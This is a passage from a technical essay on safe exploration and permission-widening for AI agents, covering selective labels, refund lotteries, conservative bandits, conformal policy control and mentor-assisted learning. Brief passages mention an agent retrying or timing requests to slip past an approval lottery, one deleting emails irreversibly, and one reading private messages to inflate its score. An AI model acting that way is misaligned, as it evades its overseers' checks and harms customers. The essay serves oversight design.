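Letting the learner choose the order can help more. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner sees all the items in advance and picks which to judge next. Imagine that everyone above some unknown credit score repays and everyone below it defaults. A lender who starts with the highest score and works down will make one bad loan and then know to stop. If an adversary chose the order, and scores could be arbitrarily fine, the same lender could go on making mistakes indefinitely. This supports the common practice of widening permissions from easy tasks to hard ones, but only where people can rank the tasks correctly and outcomes involve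 no luck. Devale and colleagues prove that when outcomes are noisy, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule again grows roughly as √n for n items, even when the learner picks the order.

### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

Most lenders approve everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above a fixed cut-off c and refuse everyone else. In the model of Kilbertus and colleagues, a repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c and a refusal earns nothing, so c is the repayment rate at which lending breaks even.

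They simulated a new bank with c = 0.7, using the real distribution of FICO scores (a US credit score). The bank first lent only to applicants above a starting cut-off. It then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the repayments, and from then on lent at scores where the model predicted that more than 70% of applicants would repay. Each run drew 10,000 applicants. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the bank's final rule was essentially useless, however much data it had. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

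Two theorems describe how this happens. The first applies when the current rule refuses everyone in a group of applicants who are worth approving. Since the record has no cases from that group, a rule that refuses them scores the same on the record as one that approves them. So at least one of the rules that score best on the record is worse than the best possible rule.

The second theorem covers repeated retraining. It assumes that the starting rule is stricter than the best one, and that each update is very unlikely to approve anyone the previous rule refused. If the chance of such an approval is at most 0.1% per update, the probability that the bank still doesn't have the best rule after 100 updates is at least about 90%. The assumption about updates suits learning methods that change a rule only when it has made an error on the training data. If a strict rule's approved borrowers all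 repay, such a method finds no error and leaves the rule unchanged. With logistic regression, a wrong cut-off can persist but isn't certain to, because the method extrapolates below the cut-off and may extend approvals by luck.

The bank can avoid this problem by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues call this an exploring policy and prove that its data are enough to find the best rule. Deciding every application by coin flip would qualify, but they consider that unacceptable or unethical in practice. A milder version approves everyone predicted to be worth lending to and gives the others a smaller chance the worse their predicted prospects are.

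They compared these policies with fixed cut-offs on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, treating each record as a decision whether to grant parole. The fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had better total results, even counting what they lost while learning. They also treated white and other offenders more equally. The researchers could run this test because the data include an outcome for everyone, though they concede that the data probably had selective labels too.

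### How long to keep trying

In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), Dennis Wei of IBM Research worked out how a lender should balance the cost of learning against later profit. Wei starts with applicants who all look alike. The lender doesn't know their repayment rate and updates an estimate after each loan. Later loans count for less, by a constant factor γ per applicant. An earlier workshop paper, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), gives the proofs for this case.

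The best policy is then to approve applicants whose estimated repayment rate is above a cut-off, which rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. Early on, the lender should approve some applicants it expects to lose money on, because the results will inform many later decisions. With more data there is less left to learn, so the lender should be stricter.

Suppose c is 0.7 and, before the first loan, every repayment rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. The first loan then has a 50% chance of repayment and an expected loss of 0.2. If each loan counts for 1% less than the one before, simply lending until the first default is worth about +0.43 in total, so the first loan is worth making. If each loan counts for 20% less, even learning the exact repayment rate from the first loan would be worth only 0.18, which is less than the expected loss, so the lender should refuse from the start.

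A refusal leaves the estimate unchanged, so once the best policy stops approving loans, it never starts again. In the example with the 1% discount, defaults on the first two loans make stopping optimal. But a group in which 90% of people repay will begin with two defaults one time in a hundred. A lender following the best policy would then refuse this good group forever.

The result changes if the lender cares only about its average payoff over an unlimited future, without discounting. Any finite loss from learning is then negligible, and Wei proves that the lender should always keep some chance of approval. A company that expects to use an agent for years has more reason to keep testing the agent on tasks it would otherwise withhold than one that plans to replace the agent next month.

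When applicants fall into a limited number of types, the best policy uses a separate cut-off for each type. For more complicated data, Wei extends the method with a model that predicts repayment and an estimate of how uncertain its predictions are. In tests on synthetic and real data, the policies for a limited number of types consistently earned more than the alternatives and needed no tuning.

### Repairing the record with a lottery

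Random approvals also let a lender estimate what would happen if it approved everyone it would otherwise refuse. Suppose an operator would refuse 2,000 of an agent's tasks, but a lottery lets each one through with probability 1 in 20. Of the 100 that go ahead, 4 fail. Each allowed task stands for 20, so the estimate is 80 failures among the 2,000, or 4%. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%, or roughly 20 to 200 failures.

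Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. If pᵢ is the probability that task i goes ahead, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, the estimated failure rate for N tasks is (1/N) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, where the sum covers only the tasks that went ahead. If every task has the same probability of going ahead, this estimate is about the same as the plain failure rate among the tasks that did.

The weights matter when the probabilities differ. Say the operator allows 1 in 10 of the 1,000 milder tasks and 1 in 50 of the 1,000 riskier ones. Of the 100 milder tasks that go ahead, 1 fails, and of the 20 riskier ones, 2 fail. The plain failure rate is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. Counting each milder failure 10 times and each riskier failure 50 times gives an estimate of 10 + 100 = 110 failures in 2,000, or 5.5%. The plain rate is lower because it includes too few of the riskier tasks.

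The lottery also avoids the problem in the bail studies, where judges acted on information missing from the files, because a random draw is unrelated to anything staff noticed, recorded or not. But the operator must know each task's true probability of going ahead, and none of these probabilities can be zero. Very small probabilities are also a problem. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that the variance of such estimates grows roughly in proportion to 1/p as the smallest probability, p, approaches zero. With a lottery of 1 in 100, only about 20 of the 2,000 tasks would go ahead. If the true failure rate were 4%, there would be a 44% chance of seeing no failures among those 20.

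People can spoil the lottery by overruling it. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports a South African experiment in which a lender's computer randomly told loan officers to approve some applicants they had just rejected. The officers, whose pay gave them a reason to avoid risk, followed the instruction in only 53% of cases, so the repayment records cover the applicants they objected to least. Karlan and Zinman could still measure how the offer affected applicants by comparing everyone marked "approve" with everyone marked "still reject", whatever the officers did next, but that comparison can't show whether the other 47% would have repaid.

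### Who bears the failures

The four failed tasks in the example do real harm to people whom a refusal would have protected. In return, the operator learns that the refusals probably block about 1,920 successful tasks to prevent about 80 failures. Those refusals are worthwhile only if a failure does more than 24 times as much harm as a success does good. A more precise estimate would require allowing more failures. To estimate a 4% failure rate to within one percentage point, the operator would need to allow about 1,500 tasks, of which about 60 would fail.

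A lender can often justify the cost of lending to applicants it would normally refuse, because it knows the most it can lose on each loan and bears most of the loss itself. In the South African experiment, the median loan was $127. Loan officers first excluded applicants they considered egregiously uncreditworthy, so the lottery covered only the marginal ones, 787 people according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. This limited the losses, but the lender could learn nothing from the experiment about the excluded group. Its managers had suspected that their branches were too strict, and the evidence suggests they were right, since the additional loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones.

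Borrowers can lose too. The loans cost 200% a year, and $127 was 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income. In surveys six to twelve months later, applicants in the "approve" group were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, but they also had more symptoms of depression and stress. Applying for a loan was consent of a kind, but the lender didn't disclose the annual rate or tell applicants that chance had played a part in the decision. In a better design, the lender would have disclosed both and promised not to report a default on an experimental loan to the credit bureaus.

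A lottery is much harder to defend when the losses fall on people who never agreed to it, or when those losses can't be compensated. If a defendant released at random commits a crime, the victim has gained nothing from the experiment, and money may not repair the harm. Contraction, the test used in the bail studies, avoids this problem by relying on releases that lenient judges have already made. Even a small lottery is unacceptable if a single failure could kill someone, because lowering the probability makes the death less likely but no less serious.

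### A lottery for an agent's refused requests

Refunds of up to $50 would be a good place for a company to start. Suppose its support agent may issue refunds only up to $20, and staff refuse anything larger. The company could let through a random 1 in 20 of the refused requests between $20 and $50. It can't lose more than $50 on any of them, and it can set a total budget for losses and stop when that is spent. Customers lose nothing if the agent pays them too much, and staff can correct an underpayment the next day.

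The software should make the draw after staff have given their verdict, and log the probability along with the result. If staff can cancel a winning request, the company needs to record every cancellation, or the estimate will have the same flaw as the South African repayment data. Staff also shouldn't supervise winning requests more closely than ordinary work, because the failure rate would then reflect their extra help as well as the agent's own performance.

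An agent creates some difficulties that a loan applicant usually doesn't. It may retry after a refusal. If each attempt has a new 1-in-20 chance of approval, a request submitted 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, so the recorded probability of 5% would be badly wrong. Drawing once per task and applying the result to every retry solves this, if the software recognises a reworded request as the same task. Kilbertus and colleagues note that approving every n-th case can replace a random draw, but a hidden random draw is safer because an agent that can see its own history might work out the pattern and time its requests to match.

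The estimate applies only to the requests in the lottery and to the version of the agent that made them. If the company leaves out refunds above $50, a good result doesn't justify allowing a refund of $5,000. The company could extend the lottery to larger refunds in steps, with a lower probability and a larger loss budget at each step. It should keep out requests such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, because no refund or budget would undo a failure.

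## Conservative bandits and conformal policy control: trying something new while staying close to a trusted baseline

The company in the refund example fixed its loss budget in advance. It could instead let the budget grow while ordinary work goes well, so that the agent may try something new once past earnings can cover a failure. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out the mathematics of this idea. They studied a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. (The name comes from slot machines, which people used to call one-armed bandits.)

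Their example is Zonlex, a fictional company looking for a better landing page. The current page brings in steady revenue, but the manager suspects that another would earn more. Standard bandit algorithms experiment heavily at the start, and Zonlex can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below its usual level at any point. The learner therefore has to keep its regret low while always keeping its total reward to at least a set share of what the baseline would have earned by then. Regret is the gap between what the learner earns and what the best option would have earned.

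Let μ₀ be the baseline's average reward per round and α the share the company is willing to lose. After t rounds, the total must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The budget is the amount by which the learner is above that line:

Zₜ = Σ μ(s) − (1 − α)μ₀t

Here μ(s) is the average reward of the option chosen in round s, and the sum covers all t rounds. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget. Choosing an option whose average reward is below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

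Suppose the baseline earns 0.8 a round and α is 0.1. The line then rises by 0.72 a round, so each baseline round adds 0.08 to the learner's margin above it. A new option's reward is unknown except that it can't be negative, so the learner has to assume it will be 0. Trying the option could therefore reduce the margin by 0.72, which takes nine baseline rounds to build up, so the learner can first try it in round 10.

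### Conservative UCB, line by line

The learner can't calculate the true budget because the new options' average rewards are unknown. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB (upper confidence bound), therefore uses a cautious estimate. The algorithm's inputs are the number of new options, the baseline's average reward, the company's limit α, and δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

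At the start of each round, the algorithm puts a margin of error around each new option's average result so far, which gives an upper and a lower limit for its true average. The margin shrinks as results come in, and the lower limit never goes below 0. For the baseline, both limits equal its known average. The algorithm then picks the option with the highest upper limit as its candidate. An option with few results has a wide margin and so a high upper limit, which leads the algorithm to explore.

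The algorithm then runs a safety check on the candidate. It adds the candidate's lower limit to the lower limits of all its choices so far, then subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t. If the result is zero or more, it tries the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds to the budget. It then records the reward and starts the next round. Each check uses the latest limits for past rounds too, so later evidence that an option is good also raises the value counted for earlier trials of it.

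With probability at least 1 − δ, the true averages stay within their limits in every round, in which case the total never falls below the line. If the baseline's average is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it as it runs, and regret still grows at the same rate.

How soon the learner can try the new option again after round 10 depends on how it counts the result. Wu and colleagues also give a rule that counts the rewards actually received. If the new option earns 1 in round 10, the total is 9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2. The line for round 11 is 7.92, so the learner can try the option again at once, even if it might earn 0. If the option earns 0 in round 10, the total is 7.2, exactly on the line, and the learner must play the baseline for nine more rounds before trying again in round 20. This rule works no matter how the new options' rewards are generated, as long as they are between 0 and 1 and the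 baseline always earns the same.

Conservative UCB is much slower to credit good results. One good result could be luck, so the option's lower limit stays at 0, and the next trial can't happen until round 20 whether the first result is good or bad. With one new option, a δ of 5% and the simplest margin in the paper, the lower limit first rises above 0 after 26 perfect results in a row, at round 260. A sharper formula in the same paper reduces this to 8 results, at round 80.

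Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, show that these cautious estimates cause most of the delay. In their simulation, a version of Conservative UCB given the true budget had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no constraint, while the ordinary version had far more. Their algorithm uses the actual rewards, minus an allowance for luck. It also looks for the most promising option within the budget, whereas Conservative UCB returns to the baseline if its top candidate is too risky. They also consider checking the total only at set times, such as every few days. This speeds up learning, but between checks the total can fall below the line.

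### What the guarantee costs

The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save the whole budget before trying anything new. The learner plays the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the largest total loss it could incur while learning, then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm without further checks. That algorithm's worst-case regret over n rounds with K new options is about √(Kn), ignoring constants and logarithms. Saving that much at αμ₀ a round takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds, and in each of them the learner forgoes the extra reward a better option would have earned.

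BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the ordinary regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 12.5 in the example, while Conservative UCB's guarantee adds a separate term of about K/(αμ₀). For 4 new options and 10,000 rounds, these formulas give a regret of roughly 2,500 for BudgetFirst and 200 + 50 = 250 for Conservative UCB. Over a million rounds, they give 25,000 and 2,050. The real figures depend on the constants, but the gap widens because the added term hardly grows with time.

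Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Any algorithm that meets the constraint has, on some set of options, regret of at least a constant times the larger of √(Kn) and K/(αμ₀). This holds even if the total only has to be above the line after the last round.

A very strict limit prevents almost all learning. With α at 0.01% and 10,000 rounds, the learner in the example could try an unknown option only once, in the last round, too late to use the result.

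### Context, sequences and comparisons

A company's options usually suit some customers better than others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each possible decision by a list of features, such as the customer's age and the type of advertisement, and assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. A result for one customer can therefore help predict rewards for others. The learner tries a new decision only if its total reward would stay above the minimum set by the baseline, even under the worst weights that still fit the data. This caution adds at most a fixed amount of regret, however long the learner runs.

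Kazerouni and colleagues note that a company can know precisely how much its baseline earns but little about the weights, because the baseline's data cover only a limited range of decisions. An agent's record of safe tasks has the same limitation.

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation in which the learner makes its next decision. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can look safe by itself but lead to a state from which the learner can't return to the required level of performance. Going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget either, because the baseline now starts from a worse state than it would have reached on its own.

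They had to reconsider what the learner should compare with the baseline, and settled on the expected total reward, from the starting point, of the sequence of policies it has used. Comparing the rewards actually received would be too strict, since even the best possible policy sometimes fails through bad luck. Long-run averages would be too loose, because a policy with a good average can do badly for a long time first. Their proof assumes that whatever the learner does, it will eventually return to every possible situation, which rules out irreversible harm such as deleting a file that has no backup.

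*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) extends the method to learners that see only comparisons, such as a user's judgment of which of two language model answers is better. Such comparisons show the difference in quality between two answers but not how good either is, so they would look the same if every answer became equally worse. Deb and colleagues prove that the safety check from Kazerouni and colleagues can therefore fail badly in this setting. They give a counterexample in which regret grows in proportion to time, even though the learner knows exactly how good the baseline is.

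The solution is to score each answer by its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on the differences between answers. When the budget runs out, the learner shows the baseline next to an answer it wants to learn about, because it would learn nothing from comparing the baseline with itself. Only the better answer in each pair counts towards the constraint, so any pair that includes the baseline is acceptable, though the other answer the user sees may be poor.

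In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with α at 5%, the ordinary algorithm's cumulative score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%. Its regret was 1.39 times the ordinary algorithm's, but always showing the baseline would have led to 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. The method worked in this simulation, but the results don't test the proof, because the researchers tuned both algorithms beyond what their theory covers.

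### Why a good total is not enough for trust

For Zonlex, the total is the right thing to protect. The company needs cash to operate, and a bad hour on the website is harmless if the month's revenue is fine. But an agent's failures often harm particular people, and a limit on the total doesn't protect them. In the example, the budget is 80 after 1,000 baseline rounds. Each complete failure uses 0.72 of it, so the learner could then fail completely 111 times in a row without breaking the limit. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) calls this saved credit a "budget reservoir" and notes that an algorithm can satisfy the limit on the total while individual decisions are unsafe.

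A larger loss makes the problem worse. Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards are between 0 and 1. Suppose one of the agent's new options is a bulk deletion that would cancel the gains from 50 perfect rounds, a reward of −50. An algorithm that uses 0 as the worst possible reward would allow the deletion in round 10. The total would then fall from 7.2 to −42.8, violating the guarantee, since the limit requires 7.2.

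If the company gives the algorithm the true worst case, the first attempt has to wait until round 635, when 634 baseline rounds have added 50.72 to the budget, exactly enough to cover the loss. So even with correct information, the rule only delays the deletion. Six hundred well-written emails can offset one destroyed archive, although they are no evidence that the agent can be trusted with the archive. Waiting longer doesn't help if no budget can cover the harm.

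Reward can also omit safety. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a constraint on reward relative to a baseline from safety constraints that may be unrelated to reward. A support agent that closes more tickets by reading private messages would improve its score and add to its budget. The company would need to measure and limit privacy violations separately.

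A company can reduce these problems by keeping a separate budget for each kind of task and not letting unused credit carry over. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a new budget for each episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. Its algorithm, SOOPER, can fall back on a cautious policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm done so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the harm from taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the episode's budget, it switches immediately.

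Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the limit in every episode, so a run of good episodes doesn't allow the agent to exceed the limit in a later one. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the learned model's margins of error are correct, and that there are known limits on how abruptly the environment can react. The handover also has to happen while the cautious policy can still help, so it would have been too late once Yue's agent had permanently deleted the emails.

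### A limit for every decision

A stricter approach applies the limit to each decision separately. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require the expected reward of every choice to be above a floor with high probability. They have medical treatment in mind, where it would be wrong to give one patient a worse treatment because earlier patients did well.

In the example with a baseline of 0.8, the floor would be 0.72 in every round. A completely unknown option might earn 0, so the learner could never try it unmixed, however long it waited. Khezeli and Bitar solve this by mixing the unknown option with the baseline. If a tenth of a treatment is new and the new part earns 0, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which just meets the floor. The results show which way to adjust the mixture, and as the learner becomes more certain, it can use more of what works.

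In theory, this gives up little reward. The regret of Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm grows no faster than √T log T over T rounds, which is close to the best possible rate without any safety limit. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reaches a similar rate and needs the baseline in far fewer rounds. The number of baseline rounds grows like log T, compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's bound. For 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, before constant factors.

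The main drawback is that the method assumes every mixture is possible and a tenth of a new treatment has a tenth of its effect. That is plausible for some doses of medicine or shares of an advertising budget. Many of an agent's actions can't be divided, because the agent either sends a payment or it doesn't. A 10% chance of sending the payment isn't a substitute, since the floor applies to whatever the agent actually does. An operator may be able to make a similarly small change by limiting the amount or the number of customers affected, but success with small refunds is weak evidence about much larger payments.

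The limit also applies to the expected reward, so it doesn't protect every patient. A treatment that greatly helps most patients but seriously harms 1% of them can have a higher average than the baseline and pass the test every time. Moradipari and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that their constraint prevents harm to any single patient's health. An operator that cares about serious harm needs a limit on the probability of that harm, whatever the average.

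A guarantee that holds "with high probability" for each decision can still fail many times over a long run. If each decision has a 1% chance of falling below the floor, about 100 of 10,000 decisions will. Moradipari and colleagues avoid this by dividing the allowed chance of error across all the rounds, so that the guarantee covers the whole run, but this requires wider margins.

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) measures harm separately from reward and limits the expected harm of each decision, so a high reward can't make up for exceeding the limit. The paper calls it "absolutely necessary" that the learner knows one safe action at the start, because the limit applies from the first round. It defines the safety gap as the difference between that action's harm and the limit. A smaller gap leaves the learner less room to try other actions.

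### How far may an untested policy depart from a safe one?

Bandit algorithms learn about one option at a time, but a new version of a language-model agent may behave slightly differently in thousands of situations at once. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use records from an older, safe version to decide how much of the new version's behaviour to allow. They call each version a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation.

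Conformal policy control uses a cap, β, to limit how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy does. Let π₀(a) and π₁(a) be the probabilities that the safe policy and the new policy take action a. The combined policy gives each action the smaller of π₁(a) and β × π₀(a), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy without restrictions.

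Suppose a support agent can answer a refund request in three ways, and β is 4:

| Reply | Safe policy | New policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after checking the order | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Offer store credit | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| Refund without checking | 1% | 20% | 5% |

Only the unchecked refund reaches the cap. The safe policy uses it 1% of the time, so the combined policy can use it 4% of the time before scaling, or about 5% after. To apply the combined policy, the company can let the new policy propose a reply and then accept or reject it at random. It would accept every checked refund and every offer of credit, but only one unchecked refund in five.

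The company chooses β using records of what happened under the safe policy. Suppose it has records of 1,000 replies, with 8 failures among 800 checked refunds, 4 among 190 offers of credit and 5 among 10 unchecked refunds. The safe policy's failure rate was 1.7%. To estimate the rate for the combined policy, the company weights each record by the probability of that reply under the combined policy divided by its probability under the safe one. This is the same kind of weighting as in the lottery for refused requests. At a β of 4, the weights are about 0.45 for a checked refund, 3.1 for credit and 4.8 for an unchecked refund, and the estimated failure rate is 4.0%. Without a cap, the new policy's estimated failure rate would be 11.4%.

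If the company estimated the failure rate for many values of β and chose the largest that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose estimate was too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues make two changes to address this. They add an imaginary record that is a failure and has the highest possible weight, which raises the estimate in the example from 4.0% to 4.4%. They also start with a small β, increase it step by step and stop as soon as the estimate exceeds the company's limit, even if a larger value would look safe again. With a limit of 5% and whole-number steps, the company would stop at β = 5, where the estimate is 5.1%, and use β = 4.

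### What the guarantee requires

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here α is the company's limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β could change, in relative terms, if one record were different. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and α is 5%, the guaranteed limit is 5.95% when ε is 1% and 14.5% when ε is 10%. In the refund example, if one of the five failed unchecked refunds had gone well, the company would have chosen a β of 5 instead of 4. With so few records of the riskiest action, the guarantee could be much weaker than the 5% the company asked for.

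The proof also assumes that the safe policy's true failure rate is within the limit and that losses can't exceed B. The two policies must be able to take the same actions, even if one takes some very rarely, and the company has to know the probability of each action under both policies. The kinds of request the agent receives must also stay the same, because if customers start sending more complicated requests, the old records no longer describe them.

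Exact weights take too much computation after several rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments. They estimate the highest possible weight from samples, which could miss an unusual action with a higher weight. The exact guarantee therefore applies to an ideal version of the method, and the experiments show how well the practical version works.

The guarantee holds on average over requests and over the records the company happened to collect. An agent could meet a 5% limit overall while failing on half the requests from one small group of customers. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of guarantee is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population than for judging a particular action in a particular case.

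A low limit also needs a lot of data. At a β of 4 in the refund example, the imaginary failure alone would keep the estimate above 0.1% until the company had about 4,800 records, even if none of them was a failure. The rule of three has the same problem, but the weights make it worse here.

### What the experiments tested

In the experiment closest to an agent's situation, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences were infeasible, like a protein that no cell could produce. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on its own results. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With the cap, the share stayed near the limit the researchers chose. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model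 wasted fewer attempts.

In another experiment, a learner chose which examples to study from three datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The researchers marked some examples as off limits and capped how often the learner could pick them at 20%. The method kept the learner within this cap while the learner's predictions improved, and in some cases they became more accurate than those of a learner without the cap.

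The same researchers developed a related method that filters claims instead of controlling a policy, and they tested it on a language model's answers to medical questions. The method removed low-confidence claims from the answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, it held the share of false claims at or below every limit the researchers tried. It also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

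These results are good evidence that a company can explore while keeping an average failure rate near a chosen level. But limits of 20% and 60% are far too high for actions that could seriously harm someone, and an infeasible sequence in a simulation doesn't harm anyone. The experiments don't show how the method would perform at a limit of 0.1%.

### Actions the safe policy never takes

Suppose the new support agent would sometimes change a customer's bank details, but the safe policy never does. The cap for this action is β × 0, which is 0 for every β, so the combined policy will never change anyone's bank details, however well it does with refunds and however many records the company collects. This restriction is sensible because there is no evidence about the action.

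This is the overlap condition again. To make sure that the policies can take the same actions, Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one. The new policy then has some chance of taking every action the safe one takes, but the safe policy is unchanged and may still never take some of the new one's actions. Daoudi and colleagues' method for reinforcement learning has a similar requirement. It estimates a new policy's reward by reweighting records from earlier policies, so the new policy can't differ too much from all of them.

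To learn how often the agent fails when changing bank details, the company has to change the safe policy to allow this occasionally, for example in a random 1 in 1,000 replies. Even if every one of those changes failed, the policy's overall failure rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 1.7% to 1.8%. That is well within a limit of 5%, so the method would accept the new safe policy. As in the refund lottery, though, the company should first make sure it can reverse a wrong change before any money moves.

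## Asking a mentor: learning when one mistake cannot be undone

Some of an agent's mistakes can't be reversed, such as giving a fatal dose of a drug or deleting the only copy of a file. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls any irreparable harm a catastrophe, whatever its size. Trial and error can't teach an agent to avoid catastrophes, because the agent would have to cause one to find out which action leads to it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses once between two untried actions. One leads to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

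A low average loss is also the wrong goal, because small risks of disaster accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Christiano's bound for low-stakes decisions allowed an average loss of about 0.01 over 10,000 decisions. If that loss were a 1% chance of disaster at each decision, a disaster would be practically certain.

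### Multiplying the chances

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent sees a new case at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who answers with the action they would take. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all the steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

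R = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the case at step t, yₜ is the agent's action, m(xₜ) is the mentor's action and μₜ is the payoff. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of finishing without a catastrophe and the agent has a 97% chance, the regret is 0.02. The agent never sees the payoffs, since people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

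A good algorithm's total regret must approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, and so must the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor. The agent limits regret by using more cautious settings from the start when it expects a longer run. Total regret doesn't fall during a run.

The agent also needs a reason to apply an answer about one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, meaning that doing what the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. Formally, copying the mentor's action from case x′ to case x changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.01, copying reduces safety by at most half a percentage point.

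### Why rare questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question falls to zero as T grows, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even when the mentor would never cause one.

The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L equal to 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Local generalization limits the risk from a wrong guess to 0.005%, and the average risk is half that. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in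 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's decisions follow a simple enough pattern. The agent must start with a set of candidate rules that has limited complexity and includes the mentor's rule. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules can assign two actions in every possible combination. The proof works with a finite VC dimension if there is some randomness in which cases come up. If an adversary can choose every case exactly, the proof needs the Littlestone dimension to be finite, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a learner.

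### How the agent decides when to ask

Plaut and colleagues give a simple algorithm for cases that differ in only one number. Suppose an agent decides whether to give a drug based on one blood reading, and its mentor is a doctor who gives the drug when the reading is below a cut-off the agent doesn't know. The agent divides the range of readings into narrow intervals. It asks the doctor the first time a reading falls in an interval, then reuses the answer for later readings there. An interval that contains the cut-off will lead to some wrong decisions, so after using an interval a set number of times, the agent splits it in half and asks about the half that has no answer yet.

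Suppose readings run from 0 to 1 and L is 1. Over a million decisions, one choice of settings guarantees that the agent asks at most about 158,000 questions (16% of decisions) and that its risk of a catastrophe is at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the doctor's own. Over 100 million decisions, the same formulas give limits of 5% and 0.04 points.

When cases have several features, the algorithm works like this:

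1. The agent makes a finite list of rules that approximates all the candidates and gives each the same weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability, however familiar the case looks. After an answer, it lowers the weight of the rules that disagreed and picks one that fits best. If it didn't ask, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight.
3. It checks which action this rule recommends. Among the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about, it finds the closest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
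4. If that case is further away than a set distance, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the new case. Otherwise, it follows the rule.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each adds at most 0.001% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 1%. The check covers the action as well as the case, so an agent that wants to delete a file needs a similar case in which the mentor chose to delete the file, not one in which the mentor kept it.

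Plaut and colleagues prove that, with n features, the total regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

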